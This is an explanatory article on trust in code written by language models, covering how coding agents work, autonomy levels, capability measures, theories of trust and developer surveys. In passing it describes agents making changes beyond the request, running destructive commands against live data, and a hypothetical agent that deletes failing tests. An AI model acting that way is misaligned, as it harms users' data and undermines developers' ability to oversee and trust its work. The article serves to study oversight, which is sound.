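# Trust in code written by language models: what it means, how it is measured, and how people oversee coding agents

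## How language models write code, and what is left for people to check

A large language model is a program that has learned, from large amounts of text, to continue whatever text it receives. Code is also text, so a model can write working software. Programmers began to use these models widely in the early 2020s, at first to finish lines they had started typing. As of late 2026, models write whole features, and at some companies most of the new code, while people give instructions, watch the work and check the outcome. What people have to check, and when, depends on whether they use the model for code completion, as a chat assistant or as a coding agent.

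### Completion, chat and agents

With code completion, the editor shows the model's suggestion for the rest of the line, or the next few lines, in grey as the programmer types. The programmer presses one key to accept the suggestion or keeps typing to dismiss it. They see each suggested line in its place in the code, and have already decided what the program should do and how its parts fit together.

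In a chat, the programmer describes a problem in ordinary language and the model replies with a block of code and some explanation. The programmer gets more code at once, and the model may have chosen the method as well as written the code. But nothing changes on the computer until the programmer copies the code into a file and runs it.

A coding agent removes that pause. It is a language model that plans, edits files and runs commands in a loop to finish a software task. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues of how people use OpenAI's agent Codex, distinguishes chatbot users, who get answers, from agent users, who hand over multi-step tasks to a system that inspects files and executes commands by itself. The person gives an instruction and sees the result, and may or may not read the scrolling record of the steps in between. The work between one human instruction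 and the next is called a run.

When an agent writes code, it also makes some of the decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic had a model read each session and assign every meaningful decision to either the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Each prompt led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. These percentages depend on the model's reading of the transcripts. The study also leaves out agents that run without a person in the conversation, so it probably understates how much people now delegate.

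### One task, from instruction to merged change

In an invented example, a developer at a company that stores customers' photographs online tells a coding agent to "add a nightly job that deletes user accounts inactive for two years." The company keeps its accounts in a database and its code in a repository, a shared store that holds every file and the history of every change.

The model can only produce text, so a program called a scaffold connects it to the computer. To open a file, the model writes a tool call, which is a short structured message containing a tool's name and inputs. The scaffold carries out the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes the next call. In the example, the early calls search the repository for existing nightly jobs and open the file that describes the accounts table. The table's last_login column holds the date of each customer's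 most recent sign-in.

Next the agent writes the deletion job in a file and adds a line to the schedule to run it at two each morning. The developer can read these edits as a diff, a display that marks the lines a change removes and adds. A diff leaves out most unchanged code, which saves people from rereading thousands of lines, but reviewers have to look elsewhere if they need to see the code that the new lines depend on.

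The agent also writes tests, small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the outcome with the expected one. A test might create two accounts, one last signed in to three years ago and the other last week, run the job, and confirm that only the first is gone. If the test fails, the error message goes back to the model and the loop continues. Passing the tests is evidence only about the cases that a person or the agent included.

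Some steps involve more than the project's files, such as running a command, installing outside code or contacting another computer. Before the agent takes one of these steps, the scaffold may stop and show the developer a permission prompt. Action approval is the developer's decision to allow or refuse that one step. Developers can also allow a class of commands in advance, or turn the prompts off.

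A sandbox is a closed environment that limits the agent to certain files and services, whether or not anyone is watching. This also limits the work the agent can do. For example, it cannot try out a deletion job without a database, so developers often put a practice database of made-up accounts inside the sandbox.

When the agent stops, it writes a summary, and the developer or the agent packages the edits as a pull request, a set of changes submitted for review and merging. Submitting it starts continuous integration, in which a server automatically builds the software with the change included, runs the project's tests and reports any failure. Next comes code review, in which a person, often a colleague of the developer, reads the change and judges it before it joins the shared code. If the reviewer approves, someone merges the pull request and the company releases the new version. The job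 then deletes its first accounts at two in the morning.

Real teams follow this sequence loosely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The sample was not representative because the developers were recruited through social media and a paid panel. When asked how they review an agent's code, 63% said they compare the output with the requirements and 56% said they inspect diffs. Only 38% said they rely on automated tests or build checks, and 21% on another developer.

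### Where the account-deletion job can go wrong

The code may contain an ordinary mistake. Suppose a customer opened an account yesterday as a gift for a relative who has not signed in yet, so the last_login date is empty. If the agent's code replaces an empty date with zero, and the system counts time from 1 January 1970, as many do, the account appears to have been idle for more than fifty years and the job deletes it. A reviewer who knows to look for empty dates can find this mistake in the diff, and a test with an empty date would expose it. The code might also delete an account record but leave the photographs on the disk, so the company still has personal pictures but can no longer identify their owner.

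The commands that the agent runs carry a separate danger. The agent may run the job once to test it. If the settings file on the developer's machine contains the address of the live customer database instead of the practice copy, the test deletes real accounts before anyone has reviewed the code, even though the code itself may have no errors. Wu and colleagues separate code review from action approval because a command can destroy data, and a file read can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the code that reaches the reviewer.

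The word "inactive" in the instruction is also ambiguous. The company's phone app signs in once, when the customer installs it, and then uploads new pictures every night, so a customer whose pictures were uploaded yesterday may have a last_login date from three years ago. Another customer pays the yearly fee to keep pictures stored but uploads nothing. If "inactive" means "has not signed in", code that deletes both customers is correct, and tests based on the same definition will pass. The instruction lacked a specification, a precise statement of what the code should do, that someone could check the code against. The developer may never have noticed that "inactive" needed a definition.

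This last kind of problem is familiar to people who work with agents. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, and 51% because it made changes beyond the request. About a third (34%) had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. These percentages show how many developers chose each reason, but not how often each problem occurs or how much harm it does. A single command against the live database could harm the photo company more than a year of misread instructions. When asked where they would like an agent to pause and check in, 57% of the same developers chose ambiguous instructions and 65% chose changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, both of which apply to the deletion job.

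### Five levels of autonomy

Whether the agent asks about "inactive" or decides for itself depends partly on how its developers set it up. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which it is designed to operate without the user's involvement. They treat autonomy as a choice developers make, separate from how capable the agent is. A weak agent that does simple calculations in the background all day can therefore have more autonomy than a very capable one that must consult its user before each action. They also distinguish autonomy from the range of things an agent can do, which grows with its tools. They name their five levels after the role left to the user.

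| Level and user's role | How the work divides | In the account-deletion task |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and drives the work; the agent helps on request | The developer writes the job and chooses the rule for "inactive"; the agent completes lines |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and work; the user can edit the plan or take over at any time | The developer writes the rule; the agent writes the schedule and the tests |
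| 3. Consultant | The agent leads and seeks feedback and preferences; the user steers by message | The agent proposes a plan and asks what should count as inactive |
| 4. Approver | The agent turns to the user only for obstacles, credentials and consequential actions | The agent picks last_login and asks only for the database password |
| 5. Observer | The user can read the activity log and shut the agent off, nothing more | The agent writes, merges and starts the job; the developer reads about it afterwards |

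A person can most easily catch the misreading of "inactive" at the first three levels, where they either write the rule or are asked about it. At the fourth level, the developer still makes a decision, but it concerns a password, not the rule. Feng and colleagues warn that an agent at this level cannot always tell which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval, and that users who have stopped paying attention may approve whatever appears. They add that if a level 4 agent needs only a single easy approval to cause harm, its risks are close to those of a level 5 agent. They expect the risks of level 5 agents to outweigh the benefits in most cases, with exceptions such as closed environments where mistakes cannot reach the outside world.

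The five roles are harder to tell apart in practice than in theory. Wu and colleagues first based their survey question about autonomy on them, but developers in the pilot found the options slow and hard to interpret, and the final survey used a simple scale from close supervision to independent work. One reason may be that developers take on several roles in a single session. For example, a developer might argue with the agent over the plan and then let it run every command without asking for approval, acting first as a collaborator and then, in effect, as an observer.

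### What agents could do by late 2026

The most widely cited measure of ability comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and have agents attempt the same tasks. They then fit a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The agent's time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve crosses 50%. It indicates how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

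Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements in November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The doubling time is more certain than the task lengths themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the estimated task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

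Results on real work are lower. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the research tasks that its staff delegate and that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The rate varies a good deal with the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs finished models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

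Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that at 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observes internally. The kind of task METR uses partly explains the difference. METR describes its tasks as self-contained and well specified, with answers that a program can score. The account-deletion job would fit that description only after somebody had written down what "inactive" means.

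The share of code written by AI is easier to establish for single companies than for the whole industry, where no one has measured it. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to a company filing described in a Chinese financial news item (金融界, *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写*, 2026). Google put the AI-generated share of its new code, which is subject to engineers' approval, at 75% in April, up from 50% the previous autumn (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). A 2026 survey of developers more broadly, by the toolmaker JetBrains, put the share at 47% (Cross, *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*, 2026). These percentages count different things.

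The time people have for reading has not kept up with what agents produce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that, by August 2026, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

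## What it means to trust code

Once the developer at the photo company merges the account-deletion job, customers' pictures depend on it, whether or not the developer trusts it or it deserves that trust. Trust is a person's willingness to depend on code or an agent when a mistake would do harm. Trustworthiness is how well the code or agent actually performs, regardless of what anyone believes. Reliance is what a person does with the code, such as accepting, merging or running it.

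An agent's trustworthiness, a developer's trust in it and the developer's reliance on it can each change without the others. If the vendor replaces the model behind the agent with one that handles dates less carefully, the agent becomes less trustworthy, but a developer who has not heard about the change feels as confident as before and keeps merging its work. If the agent stays the same but the developer reads that another company's agent wiped a database, the developer's trust falls. The developer still merges the agent's work because management expects everyone to use it and the job is due on Friday. Reliance can rise alone when the colleague who reviews the developer's changes goes on holiday and more of the agent's code goes in unread, although the agent is no better and the developer trusts it no more than before.

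Philosophers also distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the one trusted (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Trust*). *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (Aleti, Hoda and Ray, 2026) applies this distinction to coding agents. In its account, an agent's trustworthiness covers technical quality, transparency and accountability, social and ethical alignment, and "epistemic humility", which roughly means signalling the limits of what it knows.

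### Ability, benevolence, integrity and risk

Much of the research on trust in technology starts from a model of trust between people at work. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The person who trusts expects the other party to do something that matters to them, and is willing to depend on it whether or not they can watch or control the other party. Their willingness depends on how much ability, benevolence and integrity they see in the other party, and on their own general readiness to trust.

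Ability is skill in a particular domain, so Mayer and colleagues hold that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete unless it specifies what they are trusted to do. For example, a coding agent may write good tests but misjudge which database a settings file points to, so a developer could reasonably trust it with the tests but not with the settings.

Benevolence is the extent to which the trusted party seems to want to do good for the person trusting them, apart from any profit motive. An example is a mentor who helps a junior colleague without any reward. A coding agent has no obvious equivalent of a mentor's attachment. In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) instead look for benevolence in how the vendor designs the assistant to come across as supportive. But a vendor has a profit motive, and one that charges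 by usage could gain from an agent that does more work than the task needs.

Integrity means keeping to principles that the trusting person accepts. An agent might show it by staying within its permissions and reporting failed tests. An agent that always deleted failing tests would be following a principle consistently, but one that few developers would accept. Baltes and colleagues again focus on the people behind the tool, here on how vendors choose training data and what guardrails vendors and regulators set.

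A person's general readiness to trust, which Mayer and colleagues call propensity, matters most before there is any evidence. This is why, on their first day with a new agent, one developer lets it run commands freely while another reads every line.

When the person has to act, they weigh their trust against perceived risk, which in this model means the gains and losses they see in the situation, apart from their opinion of the other party. If trust exceeds perceived risk, they go ahead. A developer may therefore let the agent run the deletion job on made-up accounts but not on the live database, even though their opinion of the agent hasn't changed. The result then changes how the person sees the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity the next time.

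In software this last step often works badly. A month without reported problems raises the developer's opinion of the agent, even if the nightly job has been leaving deleted customers' photographs on the disk. Baltes and colleagues point out that bad code tends to cause problems late and for other people, such as reviewers, security teams and users. By then the developer may have left the company. So a developer can see little personal risk in accepting generated code while the risk to the company stays the same or grows.

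The model also explains why people sometimes act as if they trust someone or something when they do not. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who works smoothly with a distrusted coworker because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. Similarly, developers at a company that can restore its whole database in minutes can let an agent work on the accounts without trusting it, because they have little to lose.

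### Trust that fits the agent

In Mayer's model, people's trust can be misplaced. Lee and See (2004) address this problem in *Trust in Automation* for machines such as automatic control systems. They argue that trust matters because it guides people's reliance on systems too complex for anyone to understand completely. Trust plays the same role when coding agents produce more code than people have time to read.

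Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. People who trust a system too much misuse it by relying on it where it fails. Disuse is the result of too little trust, when people reject help that would have been good. With generated code, misuse takes the form of over-reliance (accepting wrong output) and disuse takes the form of under-reliance (rejecting correct output).

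Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Agents can finish much longer tasks than they could a year ago, so a developer whose trust in them was accurate then and has barely changed since has trust of low resolution.

Specificity is how finely a person adjusts their trust to different parts of a system or different situations. OpenAI's agents did far better at checking training runs than at complex coding on inference, so someone who expected the same success rate at both would be badly wrong about at least one.

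Philosophers also ask how the person came to trust. They call trust well-grounded if the other party is in fact trustworthy, which is close to what Lee and See mean by calibrated, and justified if it rests on good evidence. A person can have either without the other. In an example from Baltes and colleagues, someone relies on performance reports that turn out to be forged, so their trust is justified but not well-grounded. The same is true of a developer who trusts the deletion job because the server shows a green tick, when a configuration error nobody could have suspected kept the tests from running. A developer who picks an agent for its logo and happens to get an excellent one has well-grounded trust that isn't justified.

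The lucky developer's code works, but the developer's trust becomes a problem when the agent changes. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) calls trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. The test is to imagine making the system better or worse at what the person trusts it to do, and to ask whether the person's trust could change as a result. The developer who chose by logo fails this test, because the logo would look the same on a worse agent. So does the developer who relied on the green tick, because a server that skips the tests shows the tick whatever the code does. According to *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023), warranted trust will mostly be appropriate, but trust can be appropriate without being warranted, as the lucky choice of agent shows. Warranted trust is the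 more useful goal for anyone designing checks on code, because it requires evidence that would look different if the code were bad.

Jacovi and colleagues add that trust in an AI system is always trust that it will keep to some "contract", an explicit or implicit understanding of what it should do, and that any discussion of trust has to make the contract explicit. The photo company never made explicit what it meant by "inactive". The developer trusted the agent to delete abandoned accounts, and the agent's code deleted accounts with old sign-in dates. Even correctness is a more complicated contract than it looks. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is right half the time, no better than a coin toss, and an explanation that shows in which kinds of case it tends to be right. With the explanation, people can trust the model in those cases, although its accuracy has not changed. Similarly,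 an agent that failed at half its tasks would be much easier to work with if it failed only on the ones involving dates.

### Trusting a machine, or only relying on it

Some philosophers would object that a developer cannot trust an agent at all. Most of them regard trust as reliance plus something more, though they disagree about what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an alarm clock, which people rely on and may feel disappointed by when it breaks, but which has not betrayed them. For the philosopher Annette Baier, it makes sense to feel betrayed only by someone whose goodwill you were counting on. On this view, current AI is not conscious and has no goodwill, so people can rely on it but not trust it.

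The argument reached the newspapers in 2019, when the European Commission's expert group published guidelines for trustworthy AI. Baltes and colleagues recount that Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, called the idea of trustworthy AI conceptual nonsense and accused companies of using it for "ethics washing", or looking ethical without being so. Others have added that nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does.

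Trust may not require goodwill even between humans, since people seem to trust strangers without presuming their goodwill. Philosophers who hold risk-assessment views say that trusting someone simply means judging that the risk of relying on them is low, whatever their motives. A coding agent could be trusted in this sense, although critics complain that such views fail to distinguish trust from reliance. Other philosophers adapt theories of trust to AI or propose a separate kind of trust for it.

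Trust requires less in the psychological models than in Baier's account. Mayer and colleagues apply their definition to any identifiable party that the trusting person perceives as acting with volition. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it, because there is no other party to be vulnerable to. Jacovi and colleagues likewise count a system as AI, for their purposes, if its user attributes intentions to it. By these standards, an agent that plans, explains itself and apologises can be an object of trust because it appears to the developer to have volition or intentions, even if it has neither.

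The dispute over whether an agent can betray someone matters most for blame. If it can't, a customer who loses their pictures has a grievance against the company, the vendor or the developer who merged the code. The dispute matters less for whether people depend on generated code too much or too little, because both sides agree that people rely on machines and can do so unwisely. A person can be willing to depend on something when a mistake would do serious harm, even if that thing can't betray them.

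Scholars also disagree about how monitoring affects trust. Some philosophers argue that a person who watches another's every move is not trusting them, since trust involves leaving the other some freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia more cautiously suggests that, past a certain threshold, more monitoring may mean less trust. Mayer and colleagues define trust so that it applies whether or not the person is able to monitor the other party, but they treat actual monitoring as a sign that the person is not taking a risk. They also warn that strict controls can stop trust from developing, because people attribute good behaviour to the controls.

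Much ordinary supervision of coding agents is monitoring in this sense. A developer who reads every command before approving it shows little trust in the agent's commands, however many they approve, and an agent's good behavior inside a sandbox is little evidence of what it would do outside one. But few people check everything. A developer who reads the whole diff may still take the agent's word that it looked for other code that uses the accounts table. People can therefore monitor an agent and still trust it with whatever they leave unchecked.

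### Code that someone else wrote

People relied on code they had not checked long before language models. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how deep this reliance goes in a lecture called *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into the binary code that a computer runs. Thompson described a compiler that recognises when it is translating the program that checks passwords, and adds a secret password of his own. Anyone who read the compiler's source would find this trick, so Thompson added a second one that recognises when the compiler is translating a new copy of itself and inserts both tricks into the copy. He could then delete both from the source, and every new compiler built from that clean source with the altered compiler would still contain them. Thompson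 concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

Taken literally, this rules out trusting almost any software, since hardly anyone writes their own compiler. Thompson suggested that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software. Such trust is harder to apply to generated code. *Agentic AI Software Engineers* (Roychoudhury, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that developers trust code from a person more readily than code from a model partly because they feel they can pass the blame. A human author has a reputation in the organisation and can answer questions later, though the paper acknowledges that this often fails in practice, for instance when the person has left.

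Generated code is in one respect easier to check than Thompson's compiler. A model usually writes source code, where a careful reviewer can see its mistakes, but reading source code could not reveal Thompson's trick. This advantage disappears when nobody reads the code, or when agents build on each other's work. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain in which one agent plans a product, another designs its architecture, a third writes the code, and others review and test it. The developer approves the architecture once and never rereads it. After that, the developer relies on the design through the third agent's code, and an assumption that did no harm while the design was under discussion becomes one that the program depends on.

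V and colleagues also argue that the evidence people need depends on how they use the code. If a developer reads a patch (a small correction to existing code) before accepting it, they mainly need to know whether it is correct and fits the surrounding program. If an agent commits the same patch without anyone reading it, people also need to know how bad a failure would be, how quickly someone would notice it, and whether the agent would do the same again. The argument is conceptual, and V and colleagues did not test it on real teams.

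Baltes and colleagues describe another way trust moves along a chain, which they call "trust laundering". A developer with little confidence in a model's output accepts it anyway because the company has tests, code review and compliance checks. The developer assumes that "our tests will catch potential issues". That can be reasonable if the developer has seen the tests catch mistakes before, but it goes wrong when the tests don't deserve that trust. At the photo company, the agent wrote the tests for the deletion job and used the same reading of "inactive" as in the code, so a developer who trusts those tests is still trusting the agent's reading.

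Baltes and colleagues give a reason to expect trust laundering, though they have not measured how common it is. The developer, the reviewer and the team responsible for the tests can each regard a missed fault as somebody else's, so each feels less exposed to blame. In teams where code has clear owners, the same uncertainty about authorship can make developers more reluctant to accept model-written code.

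### What researchers and developers mean by the word

Baltes and colleagues examined how much software engineering researchers use the extensive work on trust from other fields. They searched for "trust" in the titles and abstracts of 2,670 full papers published between 2022 and 2024 in five leading software engineering conferences and journals. The word appeared in 58 papers, of which three defined it and one used an established model, that of Lee and See. One of the definitions, "the unyielding belief that the person is truthful and reliable", comes from research on contributors to open-source projects and would be hard to apply to a language model.

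The search would have missed papers that discuss trust only in the body of the text, but the contrast with neighbouring fields is large. In a smaller sample of research on information systems, 20 of 24 papers built on an existing model. In human-computer interaction, about half did. In *Mapping the Trust Terrain*, Khati, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They narrowed 4,472 papers that looked relevant to 18 that dealt with trust in language models for software engineering. They found that researchers often use trust, distrust and trustworthiness interchangeably.

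Several studies, some by employees of companies that sell AI coding tools, treat trust as the likelihood that a developer accepts what the model suggests. Of the substitutes for a definition of trust, this is the one Baltes and colleagues object to most strongly. Acceptance is a behaviour, and it also depends on deadlines, the task and how serious a mistake would be. Many developers say they distrust the accuracy of AI assistants and use them anyway. Even if acceptance did measure trust, a high rate would not show whether the trust was deserved, because a company could raise the rate by persuading developers to accept more bad code.

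Developers describe trust differently from textbooks. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools*, interviewed 17 developers at a large technology company in the summer of 2022. All had used GitHub Copilot, then a code-completion tool. For a week beforehand, the developers noted moments when the tool had pleased, disappointed or surprised them, and they discussed these in the interviews.

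Wang and colleagues sorted the answers under Mayer's three headings, though the answers did not quite match what the model would suggest. When the developers talked about ability, they mostly meant saving time, and they did not expect perfect code. One trusted the tool while knowing that its suggestions might not even compile, "because I can always go back and modify it a little bit". Benevolence included respect for the developer's skills and career. One person worried about losing their "programming muscles", and another described having to "fight with Copilot" to dismiss unwanted suggestions, as people might say of something with intentions. Under integrity, the developers wanted to know how the tool worked and what it did with their data. Their trust also varied with the stakes and difficulty of the task, as Mayer's model predicts.

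Roychoudhury and colleagues offer a longer list in an opinion piece, not a survey. They write that developers' trust has a technical side, which includes correctness, security, maintainability and adequate tests, and a human side, which includes whether the AI can justify its choices, whether it responds well to feedback and whether the code looks familiar. Some of these factors bear on whether the code is trustworthy, while others affect only whether developers trust it. Code in a familiar style is easier to check but no more likely to be correct, and developers may trust it more than they should.

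Khati and colleagues, who also surveyed 25 practitioners, report a gap between what researchers study and what practitioners expect. Their example is a developer who relies on a model for boilerplate code but hesitates to let it write tests. A single answer to "do you trust it?" would hide that difference, as well as the difference between trusting code to be right and trusting it to be worth fixing. The developer in Wang's interviews meant the second kind of trust, which suits code completion because the developer sees each suggestion before anything happens. It suits an agent less well, because a developer cannot modify a command that has already deleted the accounts.

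## Asking developers how much they trust the code

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 put the share of developers who trust AI's output at 29%, 33% and 87%, and the share who fully trust it at 4%. Most of the spread comes from differences in how the publishers worded the questions and added up the answers. Academic researchers use longer questionnaires, partly to avoid this problem.

### How a trust questionnaire works

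A single question such as "do you trust Copilot?" leaves each person to decide what trust means. Researchers therefore divide trust into components, usually taken from a theory of trust, and ask people how much they agree with several statements about each. Madsen and Gregor published one such scale in 2000, with five statements for each of five components, for computer systems that help people make decisions. For *Engineering Students' Usage and Perceptions of GitHub Copilot in Open-Source Projects* (2026), Rani, Munnangi and colleagues replaced "the system" with "Copilot" and gave the statements to 179 students who had just used Copilot on a week-long assignment. The students rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

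| Component | One of its five statements |
|---|---|
| Perceived reliability | "Copilot performs reliably." |
| Perceived technical competence | "Copilot correctly uses the information I enter." |
| Perceived understandability | "It is easy to follow what Copilot does." |
| Faith | "When I am uncertain about a decision I believe Copilot rather than myself." |
| Personal attachment | "I feel a sense of attachment to using Copilot." |

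A high score can reflect too much trust, since someone who believes Copilot over their own judgment whenever they are unsure will sometimes accept wrong code. The scale is also dated. One reliability statement is that Copilot responds the same way under the same conditions, which suits a system that follows fixed rules. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a student who knows this may disagree with the statement however much they trust the tool.

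Once researchers have the answers, they check whether the statements within a component measure one thing. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. For k statements,

alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the statements' variances / variance of the total score)

If the answers are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the separate variances and alpha is 0. If people who agree with one statement tend to agree with all of them, the total varies much more and alpha approaches 1. Researchers generally look for a value between 0.7 and 0.9. They also use factor analysis to find groups of statements whose answers rise and fall together, then check whether these groups match the planned components.

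Choudhuri, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2025) ran these checks in *What Needs Attention?* on a survey of 238 developers at GitHub and Microsoft. They measured trust with four statements from the Trust in Explainable AI scale, which is based on older questionnaires about automation. The four statements had good internal consistency, with an alpha of 0.86.

The statements about reasons for trust did less well. Choudhuri and colleagues took 17 of them from a framework that other researchers had built from interviews with software engineers. The framework sorts the reasons into five groups, but these did not fit the survey answers. They scored 0.104 on a common measure of misfit, where a good model scores below 0.06. Choudhuri and colleagues then dropped some statements and sorted the rest into four groups, which scored 0.048. They found and tested this new grouping with answers from the same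 survey, so it still needs to be tested on a new sample. One of the dropped statements, about whether the tool helps people validate its output, did not group cleanly with the others, but such help may still affect trust.

### What goes with trust

Choudhuri and colleagues used the four groups to predict how much each developer trusted generative AI tools. Team leads at the two companies had passed the survey on to their teams in February and March 2024, and 343 people responded. The researchers removed incomplete and careless answers, leaving the 238.

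The strongest predictor of trust was the quality of the tool and its output, which covered accuracy, security, performance, presentation and fit with the developer's style. With the other factors held constant, developers who rated quality one standard deviation higher scored 0.60 standard deviations higher on trust. The figure was 0.24 for whether the tool kept to the developer's goals, and 0.14 for its practical and educational value. Ease of use (0.02) and years of experience made almost no difference.

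Together the four factors explained 68% of the variation in trust. Quality had a large effect (an f² of 0.46, where anything above 0.35 counts as large), which implies that the other three factors alone would explain about 53%. Trust predicted developers' intention to use the tools (0.49), and intention predicted how much they said they used them (0.57).

These correlations come from one survey at one point in time. Good output may lead developers to trust a tool, but developers who already trust a tool may rate its output more generously. The sample came from the two companies behind Copilot, and two of the eight researchers work at GitHub.

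In a further analysis, Choudhuri and colleagues looked for factors that mattered a lot to trust but on which the tools scored poorly. Quality scored only 54 out of 100. The most urgent factor was keeping to the developer's goals. One developer suspected that AI "operates without any concrete awareness of goals", and others complained about having to check answers that looked right but were subtly wrong. This was in early 2024, before most developers had used an agent.

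### How students' trust changed with use

In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) studied whether trust changes with experience by asking 71 computer science students at the University of California, San Diego, to respond to the same six statements three times. About half had never used Copilot before. The students responded before and after an 80-minute class on Copilot, and again after a ten-day project in which they used it to add a feature to a program of about 23,500 lines. Four of the statements closely match ones by Madsen and Gregor, each from a different component. The other two are "I trust GitHub Copilot's output" and "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot".

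Shah and colleagues report that trust increased on average, but their data support this only weakly. On a five-point scale, agreement with "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" rose from 2.96 to 3.08 after the class and to 3.15 after the project, and neither increase was statistically significant. Three of the twelve changes tested (six statements, each compared before and after the class and before and after the project) were significant. After the class, students agreed more that they understood how Copilot behaves and so knew what it would do next (from 2.59 to 3.58), and that they preferred using it (from 2.38 to 2.89). After the project, they agreed more that its output was as good as a highly competent person's (from 2.86 to 3.14).

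The largest change, almost a full point, followed a class that included ten minutes on how language models work. Nobody tested whether the students had become better at predicting what Copilot would do, so they may only have felt that they had.

Shah and colleagues also asked the students whether their trust had changed. After the class, 49% said it had increased and 17% said it had decreased, yet average agreement with "I trust GitHub Copilot's output" fell slightly, from 3.18 to 3.06. After the project, 39% reported an increase and 37% a decrease. Many students' trust therefore changed, in both directions, in ways that can't be seen in the averages. Students whose trust rose mentioned correct code more often than anything else, and those whose trust fell often mentioned incorrect code. More than a third of all students said that Copilot needs a competent programmer to do the parts it can't.

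The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of using Copilot from the effect of the teaching. Rani and colleagues, who surveyed their students only once, found that trust differed by their familiarity with AI assistants (p = 0.008). But they ran many tests, and some would be significant by chance.

### Where 29%, 33% and 87% come from

Large industry surveys usually include only one question about trust. The 29% and 33% figures both come from the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) gives both figures and reports 49,009 responses, collected between 29 May and 23 June 2025. The question was about trust in the accuracy of AI tools' output, and the possible answers included "highly trust" and "somewhat trust".

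According to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*, 33% of developers trusted the accuracy of AI output, down from 43% in 2024. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) gives 29%, down from 40%. The gap of three or four points in each year is close to the 3.1% of developers who "highly trust" the output, as reported in TechRadar's *Developers are finding it hard to trust AI*. The 29% therefore probably counts only developers who "somewhat trust" the output, while the 33% also includes those who "highly trust" it.

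Trust fell by about ten points on either count. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the 2025 survey introduced a neutral option, which might explain some of the drop. But in 2024, 43% trusted the output and 31% distrusted it, so about a quarter of people had already chosen neither. A new neutral option also couldn't explain why distrust rose to 46%, as reported in Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025).

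The 2026 survey was open for seven weeks, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), published on 6 October. It drew 30,903 responses, and 14,304 people answered the question on trust. That question asked how much people trust "the output from AI tools or AI agents" in their work (Stack Overflow, 2026). It no longer mentioned accuracy, and it had a new set of answer options.

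| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| "I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions" | 6.6% |
| "I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions" | 16.3% |
| "I trust it for low-risk work tasks only" | 16.3% |
| "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" | 48.0% |
| "I do not trust it for most work tasks" | 12.3% |
| Not sure, or does not use AI tools | 0.5% |

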